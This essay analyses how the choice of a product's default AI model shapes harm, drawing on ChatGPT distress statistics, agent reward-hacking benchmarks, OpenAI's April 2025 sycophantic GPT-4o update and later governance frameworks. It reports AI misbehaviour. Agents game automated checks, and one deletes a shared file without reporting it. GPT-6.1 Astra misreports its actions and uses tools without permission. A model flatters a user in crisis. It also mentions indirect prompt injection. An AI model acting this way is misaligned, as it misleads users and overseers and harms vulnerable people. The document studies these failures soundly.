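GPT-4o's share of revenue on OpenRouter climbed to 18% after the model launched in May 2024 and was below 1% a year later. In ChatGPT, it was still the default in August 2025. The comparison is rough, since OpenRouter's customers paid for each token and could move to other companies' models. Still, being the default seems to have kept GPT-4o in wide use for months after most people who chose for themselves had moved on.

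How quickly users switched depended on the task. The half-life of a frontier version's share of tokens was nine weeks in programming and 29 weeks in role-play, while in translation its share did not decline. Programmers have good reason to pay for a more capable model, because a coding agent fails when its model does. In role-play, people may care more about a model's character. The investment firm a16z, summarising a study of OpenRouter usage, attributes some models' unexpected durability to their personality and conversational style.

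Part of the difference comes from how the researchers measured it. New versions keep gaining users for most of their first year in translation, and to some extent in role-play, so the average mixes growth with decline. The paper also measures decline from each version's peak, which gives a half-life of about 12 weeks in role-play and a little over a year in translation. Starting from the peak exaggerates the decline, because a peak is partly due to chance. The true figures probably lie between the two sets, and role-play users may be less loyal than the seven-month figure suggests.

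OpenRouter's customers are not typical AI users. Many joined because they wanted to switch between models, and programming makes up half of the classified traffic. The data leaves out consumer products such as ChatGPT and large companies with negotiated contracts. One customer may also be choosing a model for thousands of people who use its application.

Zhang and colleagues expect old versions to lose traffic at least as fast in consumer products, because companies usually switch the default when they release a new model. That decline would not show that users had actively chosen the new model. In August 2025, for example, ChatGPT's users stopped using GPT-4o almost overnight because OpenAI moved them to a newer model.

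### Default effect or lack of access

For ChatGPT as a whole, lack of access could explain most of why users stay with the default. Free users have been unable to select another model in Chat since August 2026. If 5% of users pay, then 95% would be on the default even if every subscriber picked a model by hand, and "the vast majority use only the default" would be true without any inertia.

The default effect looks large among people who have a choice, though none of the evidence measures it precisely. The Plus figures and the Claude Code episode are more useful than the 0.1% because the people counted in both cases could have chosen differently.

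The two causes also overlap, so we can't cleanly separate how much each contributes to users staying with the default. Before August 2025, only 7% of Plus subscribers used a reasoning model on a given day, even though their plan included them. Free users would probably have been no more interested. If OpenAI gave free users the full model picker, most would probably still use the default, even though lack of access would no longer be the reason.

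## What gives a default its safety weight

Most people keep the default model, but this affects safety only if some of a company's models are safer than others. A default's safety weight is the change in expected harm when a company makes one variant the default instead of another. Expected harm is an average over possible outcomes, weighted by their probability, so a 1% chance of hurting 1,000 people counts the same as certainly hurting ten.

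A default's safety weight is measured relative to an alternative. Estimating the safety weight of GPT-5.6 Luna as ChatGPT's free default requires naming the model that would replace it.

### The formula

Start with the number of people who use a product in a week, *N*. Multiply it by *s*, the share who use whichever model the company makes the default. Some of them will be in a situation where a bad answer could do damage, such as asking about an overdose, and *r* is the share who are. The model answers badly in some of those situations, at a rate *b*. Severity, *v*, is the average damage that one bad answer does. The product of all five is the expected harm for the week:

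*H = N × s × r × b × v*

If two candidate models differ only in how often they answer badly, at rates *b₁* and *b₂*, the safety weight of choosing the first over the second is:

*W = N × s × r × v × (b₁ − b₂)*

This difference excludes people who select a model by name, because they would use the same model under either default as long as the company keeps both available. It includes everyone who has no model picker. The safety weight is therefore the same whether people stay with the default out of inertia or because they have no alternative.

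Because the factors multiply, an estimate of *r* that is ten times too high makes *W* ten times too high. The factors can also affect each other. A warmer model might give bad answers no more often than a plainer one but still raise *r* by leading more people to rely on it emotionally.

### ChatGPT users in distress, October 2025

OpenAI once published figures for part of the formula. On 3 October 2025, it updated ChatGPT's default model to better recognise and support people in distress, according to its *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025). Later that month, OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimated that in a given week, about 0.15% of users had conversations with explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent, 0.07% showed possible signs of psychosis or mania, and 0.15% showed signs of heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT.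 ChatGPT then had about 800 million weekly users.

OpenAI also reported that the update led to 65% to 80% fewer responses that fell short of its standards. Because this is a relative change, the table below needs an assumed starting rate. It uses the lower figure, 65%, and an assumed 90% share of users on the default.

| Sign in a week's conversations | People, out of 800 million | Fewer people getting a bad answer, if 1% got one before | Fewer, if 10% got one before |
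|---|---|---|---|
| Possible suicidal planning or intent | 1,200,000 | 7,000 | 70,000 |
| Possible psychosis or mania | 560,000 | 3,300 | 33,000 |
| Heightened emotional attachment | 1,200,000 | 7,000 | 70,000 |

If 90% of the people with signs of suicidal planning were on the default model, that would be 1.08 million people. If one in ten of them had been getting a bad answer, a 65% cut would lower that number from 108,000 to about 38,000, a drop of about 70,000. The rows can't be summed because the same person can appear in more than one.

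The starting rate affects the result far more than the exact share of people on the default. Lowering that share from 90% to 70% would reduce the 70,000 to about 55,000, while lowering the starting rate from 10% to 1% would reduce it to 7,000. The table also leaves out severity. A kind reply that forgets to mention a crisis line and a reply that encourages a delusion can both fall short of OpenAI's standards, but the second can do more harm.

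The Decoder's *OpenAI tightens ChatGPT safeguards for mental health conversations* reports a comparison of two models that had each been the default. Outside experts reviewed more than 1,800 responses and found 39% to 52% fewer problematic answers from GPT-5 than from GPT-4o. If the same reduction held in everyday use and GPT-4o had answered badly 10% of the time, making GPT-5 the default would have spared between 42,000 and 56,000 people in the suicidal planning group a bad answer each week.

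These figures are dated, because ChatGPT's default has changed several times since, and OpenAI doesn't appear to have published newer estimates of how many users are in distress. In May 2026, OpenAI described further work on warning signs of self-harm and harm to others that are spread across many messages. If the 2025 share still held, 1.5 million of the billion weekly users in August 2026 would show signs of suicidal planning, but the share may have changed as the product reached new users.

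### Why hard test cases give the wrong rate

OpenAI's own tests are a poor source for the missing starting rate because OpenAI built them around difficult cases. The Decoder reports that before the update, the model followed OpenAI's rules in 27% of test cases involving psychosis and broke them in the other 73%. If the model had failed that often for the 504,000 people in that group who were on the default, 368,000 of them would have gotten a bad answer every week. The real number was almost certainly far lower.

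A made-up example shows how large the gap can be. Suppose 500 of every 10,000 real conversations with signs of psychosis are as hard as the test cases, and the model fails in 73% of those and 1% of the rest. It would then fail in 460 of the 10,000, or 4.6%. After the update, the model broke the rules in 8% of the test cases. If nothing changed in the easier conversations, failures would drop to 135, or about 1.4%.

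In this example, failures fall by 89% on the hard cases and by 71% overall. The 71% drop is within the range OpenAI estimated for real use, but other mixtures of hard and easy conversations would fit just as well, so the example can't be used to work out the true starting rate.

Two models can even rank differently on a hard test than in everyday use. If the update had also raised failures in the easier conversations from 1% to 5%, the model would have looked much better in the tests while failing in 515 conversations instead of 460. Hard cases are useful for finding serious faults and checking whether a fix worked. To estimate safety weight, a company also needs to check a random sample of real conversations.

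### Agents that cheat

An agent is a model that carries out a task on its own, for example by running programs and editing files. Some agents cheat by satisfying an automated check without doing the work, which researchers call reward hacking. The security startup Gray Swan launched its *Frontier Hazard Tracker* on 1 December 2026. The tracker measures the share of runs in which an agent cheats, averaged over 25 scenarios.

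Google's models cheated at widely different rates, according to *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026). Gemini 4 Neon cheated in 8.0% of runs, Gemini 4 Hydrogen in 18.6%, and Gemini 3.8 Flash, from an earlier generation, in 62.8%. Faisal also describes a scenario in which an agent that had to free up space in shared storage deleted a 9,100-megabyte file another team was still using, then finished without reporting the deletion.

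The formula works for agents if we count tasks instead of people. Suppose agents running on a company's default model carry out a million tasks a week. The table shows how many times they would cheat if 2% or 0.2% of those tasks offered a tempting shortcut.

| Default model | Cheating rate in the test | Cheats a week, 2% of tasks | Cheats a week, 0.2% of tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Neon | 8.0% | 1,600 | 160 |
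| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | 18.6% | 3,720 | 372 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 62.8% | 12,560 | 1,256 |

If 2% of tasks offered a shortcut, making 3.8 Flash the default instead of Neon would add almost 11,000 cheats a week. But the 2% is invented, and a test of this kind can't supply the real figure. *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* (Efroni, 2026), for example, plants loopholes in programming tasks to detect cheating automatically. Such a test measures how often a model takes an opportunity to cheat, but provides little evidence of how often ordinary work offers one.

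The cheating rate also depends on the tasks, the instructions and what the researchers count. For attacks on practice computer systems, *Every Model Cheats* (Kouremetis, 2026) cites one audit that found cheating in 0.3% of logs and another that found it in 3.4% of successful attempts. Its own study of 22 models found it in 37.1%. Stricter instructions reduced cheating considerably, though they increased it in four of the models. Gray Swan's margins of error are also wide. Claude Opus 5.5 scored 4.1%, with a plausible range of 1.2% to 7.8%. The gap between Neon and 3.8 Flash is too large to be due to chance, but chance could partly explain the gap between two Gemini 4 models.

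There is only rough evidence on severity. Reward Hacking in the Wild's *Your AIs don’t do what you want. This is really bad* collects 3,607 public complaints about misbehaving agents. An AI classifier rated 3.4% of them severe and 40.7% negligible. Most of the complaints concern misbehaviour other than cheating, and people are more likely to post about a deleted database than a skipped test, so the severe share among all cheats is probably lower.

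### Is the cheaper model the default?

Developers paid $0.75 per million input tokens for Gemini 3.8 Flash at launch, according to iClarified's *Google Launches Gemini 3.8 Flash and 3.8 Flash Cyber* (2026). That was half of Hydrogen's price when it launched in November. A company might well make Gemini 3.8 Flash the default to save money, but the table suggests that doing so would have significant drawbacks.

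The available evidence doesn't show that Google did so. Google added 3.8 Flash to AI Mode, the chatbot version of Google Search, as an opt-in menu choice for paying subscribers (Southern (2026), in *Google Adds Gemini 3.8 Flash To AI Mode*). In the Gemini app, Google put free users on a setting called Auto in October and removed their ability to switch models by hand (Li (2026), in *Free Gemini users now on ‘Auto’ models as app adds thinking levels*). Since November, whether a free user on Auto gets Hydrogen has depended on the prompt (the Chinese news site 凤凰网 (2026), in *谷歌发布Gemini 4 Hydrogen*). It is unclear whether 3.8 Flash answers any of the prompts that don't go to Hydrogen.

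Hydrogen is therefore the more realistic candidate for a default. *Introducing Gemini 4 Hydrogen* (Kavukcuoglu, 2026) called it Google's "daily driver for agentic workflows". In the example, it would add about 2,100 cheats a week compared with Neon, a fifth of what 3.8 Flash would add. But Google also promoted 3.8 Flash for agents at its launch, in *Introducing Gemini 3.8 Flash and 3.8 Flash Cyber* (Doshi and Popa, 2026), and developers may make it the default in their own apps because it is cheap.

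A cheaper variant doesn't always cheat much more often. In Gray Swan's runs, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Sol cheated 1.1% of the time and the stronger GPT-6.2 Astra 0.8%. In the same example, choosing Sol as the default would add only 60 cheats a week. Google's larger gap may have more to do with model generation than with price, since all the Gemini 4 models Gray Swan tested cheated in less than 20% of runs.

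The ranking can also change with the type of harm. Google's newest models were among the best at resisting indirect prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in a web page or file that an agent reads. A default has a separate safety weight for each type of harm, and combining them requires deciding how many cheats are as bad as one successful attack.

### Should a default meet a stricter standard?

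The argument for holding a default to a stricter safety standard than an opt-in model goes like this:

1. A model reaches many more people as the default than as an opt-in choice.
2. At the same rate of bad answers, it therefore harms more people.
3. Most of those people didn't choose it and know little about the alternatives, so they haven't accepted its risks.
4. The company can make the default safer, or pick a safer model, without making the product much worse.
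5. A company should work hardest to prevent harm where its effort protects the most people and where those people haven't accepted the risk.
6. So a default should meet a stricter standard.

The evidence on pensions, search engines and ChatGPT supports the claim about reach. The inference from reach to harm is less certain, because people who choose a model may use it differently from those who keep the default. Someone who pays for the strongest agent may let it work for hours with access to a company's files, where one mistake can do more damage than many poor answers in a chat. If such mistakes are severe enough, they could cause more total harm than the default model does, even if far more people use the default.

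The point about consent would hold even if a default had few users. But opt-in users may have agreed to less than it seems. Selecting "Sol" from a menu shows that someone wants a better answer, but doesn't do much to show that they have read the model's safety tests. If they haven't, the consent argument is a reason to tell opt-in users more about the risks as well.

Whether a safety measure makes a product worse depends on the measure. In May 2026, as part of its work on distress, OpenAI added short safety summaries that help the model keep track of warning signs. In everyday chats, users showed no meaningful preference between responses with and without them. By contrast, a model that refuses more medical questions may leave people without information they need, and that harm should be counted too. If a safer model costs more to run, the company could lower its usage limits.

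The argument also leaves open how much stricter the default's standard should be. If the default has 99 times as many users as an opt-in model, its failure rate would have to be 99 times lower to cause the same total harm, or roughly 0.01% if the opt-in model fails 1% of the time. That is probably out of reach for most kinds of failure. A more modest reading is that a company should fix the default first, because cutting its failure rate by a tenth of a percentage point protects 99 times as many people as the same cut in the opt-in model. That is a sensible way to set priorities, but it doesn't justify exposing opt-in users to a serious risk, since a bad answer hurts them just as much.

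### Three objections

**Vulnerable people may seek out the riskier model.** Some of the people most attached to GPT-4o protested when they lost it. In September 2025, OpenAI's Nick Turley mentioned the strong reactions to GPT-4o's responses and said OpenAI was testing a system that moved sensitive conversations to another model (statement reprinted in Willison, 2025). Unlike a safer default, such a system can protect people who have chosen a model themselves.

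Still, on numbers alone, the default deserves more attention unless vulnerable people are very strongly drawn to the alternative. Suppose 1% of 800 million users choose a riskier model, and they are ten times as likely as everyone else to show signs of suicidal planning in a given week. If the rate is 0.15% among users of the default and 1.5% among users of the riskier model, about 1.19 million people would show these signs on the default and 120,000 on the riskier model. The two groups would be the same size only if nearly 15% of those who chose the riskier model showed these signs each week.

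The 120,000 users also don't add to the safety weight, since they would use the riskier model under either default. The objection does reduce the weight if most vulnerable users have already moved, because a change of default would then affect fewer of them.

Deliberate attackers mostly pick the most useful model, whatever the default is. Someone who wants help with a chemical weapon has a reason to open the model picker, try several companies and keep trying after a refusal. In Gray Swan's tests of safeguards against chemical misuse, single attempts succeeded 2.3% of the time against GPT-6.2 Sol and 1.4% against GPT-6.2 Astra. If attempts were independent, the chance of at least one success in 100 would be about 90% for Sol and 76% for Astra. Real attempts aren't independent, but persistence narrows the gap between models, and an attacker can always use the one with the weakest safeguards.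 Restricting who can use a dangerous model is a better defence against these attackers than making it opt-in.

The formula shows how much this changes the safety weight. Suppose 100,000 risky situations arise each week, and one model responds badly to 2% of them and another to 6%. If the situations arise by accident and 90% of the people involved use whatever the default is, making the worse model the default adds 3,600 bad responses a week. If they are attempts at misuse and only 5% come from people who use whatever the default is, it adds 200. Those 200 still matter, because some people act on impulse and a refusal may be enough to stop them.

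A default's safety weight can be especially large when the harm is diffuse, meaning that each person is harmed a little and may never notice. Suppose a default model flatters people slightly too much, making them a bit more confident in bad decisions. Nearly every conversation about a personal decision is then risky, and few users will switch models because they can't see the problem. The average harm is small, but the total can be large because hundreds of millions of people use the model.

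**Companies notice faults sooner in widely used models.** Suppose a fault visibly hurts someone in one of every ten million conversations, and the company notices after 50 cases and takes ten days to fix it. A default with 100 million conversations a day causes ten cases a day, so the company notices after five days, and 100 more people are hurt before the fix, for a total of 150. An opt-in model with a million conversations a day takes 500 days to reach 50 cases, and one more person is hurt before the fix, for a total of 51.

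The default has 100 times the traffic but causes only about three times the harm, so the objection has force for visible faults. It also suggests that a company should spend money on faster repair, because repair speed now matters most. If the company could withdraw the default within a day, the total would fall from 150 to 60.

None of this helps much when users don't recognise the harm. Someone who becomes too dependent on a chatbot may be very satisfied with it, and an agent that cheats produces work that appears to pass. In these cases, having more users increases the harm without adding many complaints.

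### When one fault reaches everyone

Expected harm is an average, so it doesn't show whether harm comes from rare, large failures or more frequent, smaller ones. Suppose a billion people use one default, which has a 1% chance each year of developing a fault that harms one user in 1,000. That fault would harm a million people. If the same people were divided equally among ten models with the same risk and unrelated faults, the chance of at least one failure each year would rise to almost 10%, but each failure would harm 100,000 people. Expected harm is 10,000 people a year in both cases.

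A fault in a default model can affect many people at once, which is called correlated failure. For example, the April 2025 update that made ChatGPT flatter its users changed the default for everyone. Many failures at once can do more damage per person than the same number spread over time, because crisis lines and hospitals have limited capacity, and people who compare answers with friends may not notice the error if they all asked the same model. When this happens, severity in the formula rises with the number of people affected. However, a single repair to a shared model also reaches everyone.

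Economists and computer scientists call reliance on one system algorithmic monoculture. In *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare* (2021), Kleinberg and Raghavan modelled firms that compete to hire from the same pool of applicants. They showed that the firms can hire worse employees overall when they all use the same algorithm, even if it is more accurate than each firm's own judgement, because they lose the benefit of independent opinions. The result doesn't apply directly to chatbot users, who don't compete for a limited supply of answers, but they also lose independent opinions when they rely on the same model.

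Spreading users across several models would help less than the example with ten models suggests, because different models make similar mistakes. Kim, Garg and colleagues compared more than 350 language models in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025). On one set of questions, two models that were both wrong gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time, well above chance. Errors were more alike among models from the same company, and among larger and more accurate models, even from different companies. A company that splits its users between its own Sol and Luna should therefore expect less protection than if half of them used a competitor's model.

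Agents can also pick up faults from each other while they work. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments with 20,111 agents built on six leading models. When agents saw that a teammate's cheat had been accepted, 94% of them cheated. When an AI reviewer had rejected the cheat, 34% still did. In networks of 256 agents, 44% of those with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of those without one.

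The table of Gemini models counts each task separately, so it leaves out the effect one agent's cheating can have on other agents that share its work. A model that rarely cheats alone may cheat often in a team once one agent has found a shortcut, so its score in a single-agent test would understate the harm it could do as a company's default for agent teams.

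## How labs decide which model becomes the default

When companies choose a default model, they consider how much users like each candidate, how fast it answers and what it costs to run, as well as how often it fails in ordinary use. A company that only wanted to minimise harm would compare only the failure rates. Companies have stated some of their reasons themselves, journalists have reported others, and the rest have to be inferred from what the companies did.

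OpenAI described its process in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (May 2025), after withdrawing an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model. The company said it tests each candidate model on maths, coding, chat and personality, and treats the results as a proxy for usefulness. It also runs safety tests that can block a launch, though at the time these dealt mostly with malicious users. It tested for deception and for hallucination, where a model presents false statements as fact, mainly to track progress. Employees also spend time talking to the model, in what OpenAI calls "vibe checks". Finally, OpenAI runs an A/B test, giving the new model to a small number of users and looking at their ratings, their preferences between pairs of answers and how much they use it.

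Companies have also mentioned simplicity, which was Nick Turley's aim for ChatGPT, and speed and usage limits, which Anthropic gave as reasons for the lower default effort in Claude Code.

The role of return visits became known mainly through reporting. OpenAI's account of its A/B tests refers only to "usage patterns". *What OpenAI Did When ChatGPT Users Lost Touch With Reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025), a New York Times investigation, drew on interviews with more than 40 current and former employees. It reported that by April 2025, the share of users who returned each day or week had become an important measure of success.

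The influence of running cost on the choice of default is mostly inferred. Google and OpenAI have tended to choose defaults that are cheaper to run than their strongest models, and when OpenAI rolled back ChatGPT's router for free users in December 2025, those users got a faster, cheaper model. If a billion people each sent 20 messages a week, a stronger default that cost one cent more per message would add $200 million a week to the company's costs. Companies short of computing capacity also have a reason to retire old models.

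Outsiders can't tell how much weight OpenAI gives each criterion. Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* (July 2025) noted that the company had not disclosed the internal benchmarks it uses to decide when to release a new version. But in one documented case, the GPT-4o update, the criteria conflicted.

### The April 2025 update to GPT-4o

OpenAI launched GPT-4o in ChatGPT in May 2024 and had made five major updates to it by April 2025. For each update, engineers test many small changes to the training process separately, then combine them into one model. Part of the training is reinforcement learning. The model writes answers, several reward signals score them on qualities such as correctness, helpfulness and safety, and the model becomes more likely to produce answers like the high-scoring ones.

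For the April update, OpenAI added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of answers. These ratings are useful because a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong, but people also tend to reward answers that agree with them. OpenAI believes that the new signal and other changes together weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy, a model's tendency to flatter users or agree with them at the expense of honesty.

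This can happen even if no single change looks harmful. Suppose the main signal scores a frank answer 0.8 and a flattering one 0.6, while users' ratings score them 0.5 and 0.9. The model learns to give whichever answer has the higher combined score.

| Training setup | Frank answer | Flattering answer |
|---|---|---|
| Main signal only | 0.80 | 0.60 |
| User ratings count for 30% | 0.71 | 0.69 |
| A second change raises users' rating of flattery to 1.0, but ratings don't count | 0.80 | 0.60 |
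| Both changes together | 0.71 | 0.72 |

Each change passes if engineers test it alone, because the frank answer still wins, but it loses when the changes are combined. OpenAI suspected something similar, since the update also changed memory and the freshness of the model's data, and each change had looked beneficial individually. It found that memory made sycophancy worse in some cases, but had no evidence that it did so broadly.

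OpenAI called this an early assessment, and the model's instructions may also have contributed. Georgetown Law quotes Aidan McLaughlin, an OpenAI model designer, as saying that the update launched with a system message (standing instructions the model receives before every conversation) that had unintended effects.

The update looked good in most of OpenAI's tests. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that engineers made many versions and kept the handful with the best scores for intelligence and safety. According to four employees, users in the A/B tests preferred the answers of a version known internally as HH and were more likely to return to it daily.

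The objection came from Model Behavior, the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone. A member told the reporters that HH had felt off because it was too eager to keep conversations going and validated users in over-the-top language. OpenAI's launch checks included no specific test for sycophancy, so the testers had only their impressions to set against the favourable numbers. The company launched HH because users in the trial had liked it, and later called this the wrong decision.

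The two accounts differ on how clear the warning was. OpenAI wrote that nobody had explicitly flagged sycophancy in hands-on testing, and that some testers were more concerned about a change in tone and style. But three employees told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that Model Behavior had created a Slack channel to discuss the problem of sycophancy. Both accounts could be true if the discussion never became a formal objection, since excessive praise is also a matter of tone. If the employees are right, though, OpenAI's account makes the warning sound vaguer than it was.

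Willison (2025), in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*, considered the biggest mistake to be letting automated tests and A/B tests outweigh testers' vibe checks. The A/B test was also poorly suited to catching sycophancy, because OpenAI had trained the model partly on user approval and then tested it by measuring user approval. A model that had learned to win approval through flattery would do well on both. The testers' doubts were more informative than they looked because they didn't depend on user approval.

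OpenAI released the update over Thursday 24 and Friday 25 April. Users quickly posted examples of absurd praise. ChatGPT told one user that their idea of opening a "soggy cereal cafe" had potential. More worryingly, when a user claimed to have stopped taking medication and to be hearing radio signals through the walls, ChatGPT replied that it was proud of them for speaking their truth.

By Sunday, OpenAI had decided to withdraw the update. It changed the system message late that night to reduce the harm, and on Monday 28 April it began restoring the previous version, a process that took about 24 hours. HH had been everyone's default for only about three days, but 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

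Sam Altman wrote that "the last couple of" updates had made ChatGPT too sycophantic, and Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that these included GG, the March update OpenAI went back to. OpenAI nevertheless described GG as having more balanced behaviour. It didn't go back further because it didn't want to lose GG's improvements in maths, science and coding. So capability helped decide which model became the default even during a safety rollback.

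The reporters found nearly 50 cases of people who had mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT, of whom nine went to hospital and three died. The cases suggest that withdrawing HH didn't solve the wider problem, but they don't measure the damage HH did. Many of the conversations the reporters describe took place before or after HH's three days as the default, and nobody knows how many of the crises would have happened without a chatbot.

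### OpenAI's promises and what became of them

OpenAI's most important promise was to treat behaviour problems, including hallucination, deception, unreliability and personality, as grounds to block a launch. It promised to do so based on indirect measurements or testers' impressions, even when A/B tests looked good. The table compares its main promises with the evidence available by late 2026.

| Promise | Evidence |
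|---|---|
| Block launches over bad behaviour | OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra in September 2026 after poor alignment tests |
| Add sycophancy tests to launch checks | OpenAI now publishes scores for a related problem, emotional dependence |
| Explain even subtle updates and their known limits | OpenAI published a safety addendum for the October 2025 update to the default model |
| Offer several default personalities | Users could choose among several by November 2025 |
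| Give hands-on testers more weight, and sometimes run an opt-in "alpha" trial before launch | Difficult to check from outside |

OpenAI also said it would improve its offline tests and A/B tests, train the model more explicitly against sycophancy, and look for ways to use broader public feedback in setting ChatGPT's default behaviour.

A lab may test a model and still launch it after a poor result. OpenAI scheduled GPT-6 Luna to replace GPT-5.6 Luna for free users even though the new model had a lower score on emotional dependence. That doesn't necessarily break the promise, because a lower score can still be acceptable. But the change affected the default for free users, who have the least choice, so OpenAI had good reason to explain why the lower score was acceptable.

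The testers' influence is harder to judge, because the public may never learn that OpenAI delayed a launch over a bad vibe check. TechCrunch reported that OpenAI later placed the Model Behavior team under the head of post-training, the stage of training in which the model learns how to respond to users. This could help the team prevent sycophancy during training instead of objecting to a finished model. It could also make objecting harder, since the team would report to the person responsible for the model it was criticising.

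Georgetown Law complained in July 2025 that OpenAI had published no technical details of its fixes and had not arranged for independent verification. OpenAI has since made some progress on verification. On 16 November 2026, it announced in *Our first phase of embedded assessments* that four outside organisations, Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire, would evaluate its models' alignment, its safeguards and its monitoring. They start more than a year after the GPT-4o update, so we can learn more from their work about OpenAI's current checks than about whether the 2025 fixes worked.

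### Engagement and caution

The GPT-4o decision was part of a longer disagreement inside OpenAI about how much usage should matter. Turley told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that OpenAI had hired an audience measurement company in early 2023 to track how often people used ChatGPT. This was controversial among colleagues who had judged their work by how impressive the research was.

In late 2024, OpenAI and researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology surveyed more than 4,000 ChatGPT users and ran a month-long study of 981 people. Those who used ChatGPT most had the worst mental and social outcomes on average. Heavy use may not have caused these outcomes, since people who are already lonely or unwell may turn to a chatbot more often. Still, return visits are an ambiguous basis for choosing a default, because a model that brings people back more often may be more useful or may be encouraging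 the heavy use associated with the worst outcomes.

OpenAI's safety researchers suggested reminding people to take a break during very long sessions. According to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, some employees thought the study was too small and not rigorous enough, and the idea lapsed for months. OpenAI introduced the reminders after reports that some users had been badly affected.

By then, OpenAI was also preparing a safer default, GPT-5, which replaced GPT-4o in August 2025. GPT-5 was less validating and pushed back against delusional thinking. Psychiatrists at Stanford and the children's advocacy group Common Sense Media found it better than GPT-4o at detecting mental health problems, though it still missed harmful patterns that developed over a long conversation. Some users complained that it was colder.

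In October 2025, Turley declared a "Code Orange" in a message to all employees. Four employees with access to the company's Slack told the reporters that Turley said OpenAI was facing its greatest competitive pressure ever and that the new, safer chatbot wasn't connecting with users. The message linked to a memo whose goals included raising daily active users by 5% by the end of the year. That month, Altman announced that OpenAI had been able to "mitigate the serious mental health issues" and could let ChatGPT behave more like a friend again.

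Hannah Wong, an OpenAI spokesperson, replied that the company builds ChatGPT to help users "thrive and reach their goals". OpenAI calls its aim "healthy engagement". Wong confirmed that the company pays attention to whether users return, because this shows that they find ChatGPT useful. She also said the company had made its safeguards more reliable in long conversations.

Wong's argument is reasonable for most users, who presumably return because ChatGPT helps them with work or homework. It is a weaker defence of choosing between two models by return visits, because HH did well on that measure. To tell healthy engagement from dependence, OpenAI would need other evidence, such as how users are doing after several months.

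The memo shows that the people responsible for the default had a numerical growth target when they were deciding how warm the model should be. It doesn't prove that OpenAI gave up safety for growth, since a company can gain users by making answers faster or fixing bugs, and OpenAI updated the default that same month to handle distress better. But if they had no equally firm target for users' wellbeing, close decisions would tend to favor growth, much as the decision in April had followed the A/B results.

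### The shelving of GPT-6.1 Astra

Ray (2026) reported in *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'* that OpenAI confirmed on 28 September 2026 that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, which "didn't quite meet the bar" for safety. OpenAI had planned to launch the model in ChatGPT and Codex in October. Gangwar (2026) noted in *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps* that the announcement could have come at the company's developer conference the next day.

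The model was better than its predecessors at writing and at finishing difficult tasks without help. But Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, told the Wall Street Journal that it was worse in two areas. *OpenAI Scraps Release of New AI Model Over Safety Concerns* (Zeff, 2026) reported that the model wasn't always honest about what it had done. It also went ahead without asking the user's permission, and sometimes used outside tools and services even when this might be unsafe.

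Both faults matter more in an agent than in a chatbot. A chatbot's user can at least see a flattering answer, but a person whose agent lies about deleting a file may not find out for weeks. User ratings would be a poor check on such deception, because people would be rating the agent's false account of its work.

OpenAI's decision in September 2026 to give up a model more capable than the one it already sold is the best evidence that it kept its promise to let bad behaviour block a launch. In April 2025, it had overridden its testers' doubts and released a model that users liked. By September 2026, it had introduced what it called "a blocking alignment evaluation process before internal use", so a model could fail before employees began working with it.

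GPT-6.1 Astra, however, did badly on formal alignment tests, while HH had passed its tests and failed only in the judgement of people who had talked to it. The harder part of OpenAI's promise was to block a launch on impressions alone, which this decision didn't require. Waiting was also easier for OpenAI because it had GPT-6.2 ready by late November. The promise would be harder to keep if no successor were close and a competitor were gaining users.

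GPT-6.1 Astra might not have become a default even if it had launched, since its predecessor, GPT-6 Astra, was available in Chat only at the Pro level. By cancelling the launch, OpenAI protected people who would have selected the model as well as those who would have received it automatically. This suggests a minimum standard for every release, separate from a stricter standard for defaults.

### Does a default switch get its own review?

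In their published safety frameworks, AI companies explain when they assess a model's risks and what would stop them from releasing it. Making a model the default can change how many people face its risks, even if the model stays the same. If an opt-in model with a million users becomes the default for 500 million, its launch review may no longer reflect how much harm it could do.

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* ties its safeguards to dangerous capabilities. When a model reaches a "High" threshold, OpenAI has to reduce the resulting risks enough before deploying it. The Safety Advisory Group, a group of OpenAI leaders, recommends safeguards. Senior management accepts or rejects the recommendations, and a board committee oversees the decisions. Making a model the default wouldn't push it past a threshold, because it doesn't make the model more capable.

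The update to GPT-4o also fell outside this kind of review. Nine days before OpenAI finished releasing it, Goldman and Kahn (2025) reported that the company would stop testing models before release for their ability to persuade or manipulate people. It planned to rely instead on its terms of service and monitoring after release. There is no evidence that the old tests would have caught HH, since they concerned risks such as propaganda and election interference. But the episode shows how a framework designed for catastrophes can miss a fault that affects hundreds of millions of conversations.

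OpenAI published a second document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, in May 2026 to meet its obligations under a California law and the EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI. Under the Code, OpenAI keeps a report on each covered model's risks. It commits to reassessing those risks and updating the report if its reasons for considering them acceptable no longer hold. Its examples of when this could happen are further training that materially changes the model's capabilities, a serious incident, and a change in the model's "use or integrations into OpenAI's systems" that materially increases risk.

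A default switch isn't on that list, but the last example could cover one if OpenAI judges that the risk has materially increased. The company also says it considers the scale of possible harm, which should include how many people use a model. It may run lighter tests when it releases an updated model or believes a model's risks have changed. A new model that launches as the default would therefore get a review because it is new, but a review isn't guaranteed when OpenAI makes an older opt-in model the default.

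The regular checks also have gaps. Every six months, OpenAI decides whether to update the reports for its most capable models, but the default for most people is usually a cheaper variant. OpenAI can also skip an update if the model's capabilities haven't materially changed, if a more capable model is due within a month, or if the model counts as similarly safe or safer under the Code.

Even a full reassessment would focus on severe harm, which includes a single incident that causes more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage. OpenAI defines harmful manipulation mainly as influence operations and political interference. Slight but constant flattery would probably not meet either description, even though the choice of default matters most for diffuse harms like this.

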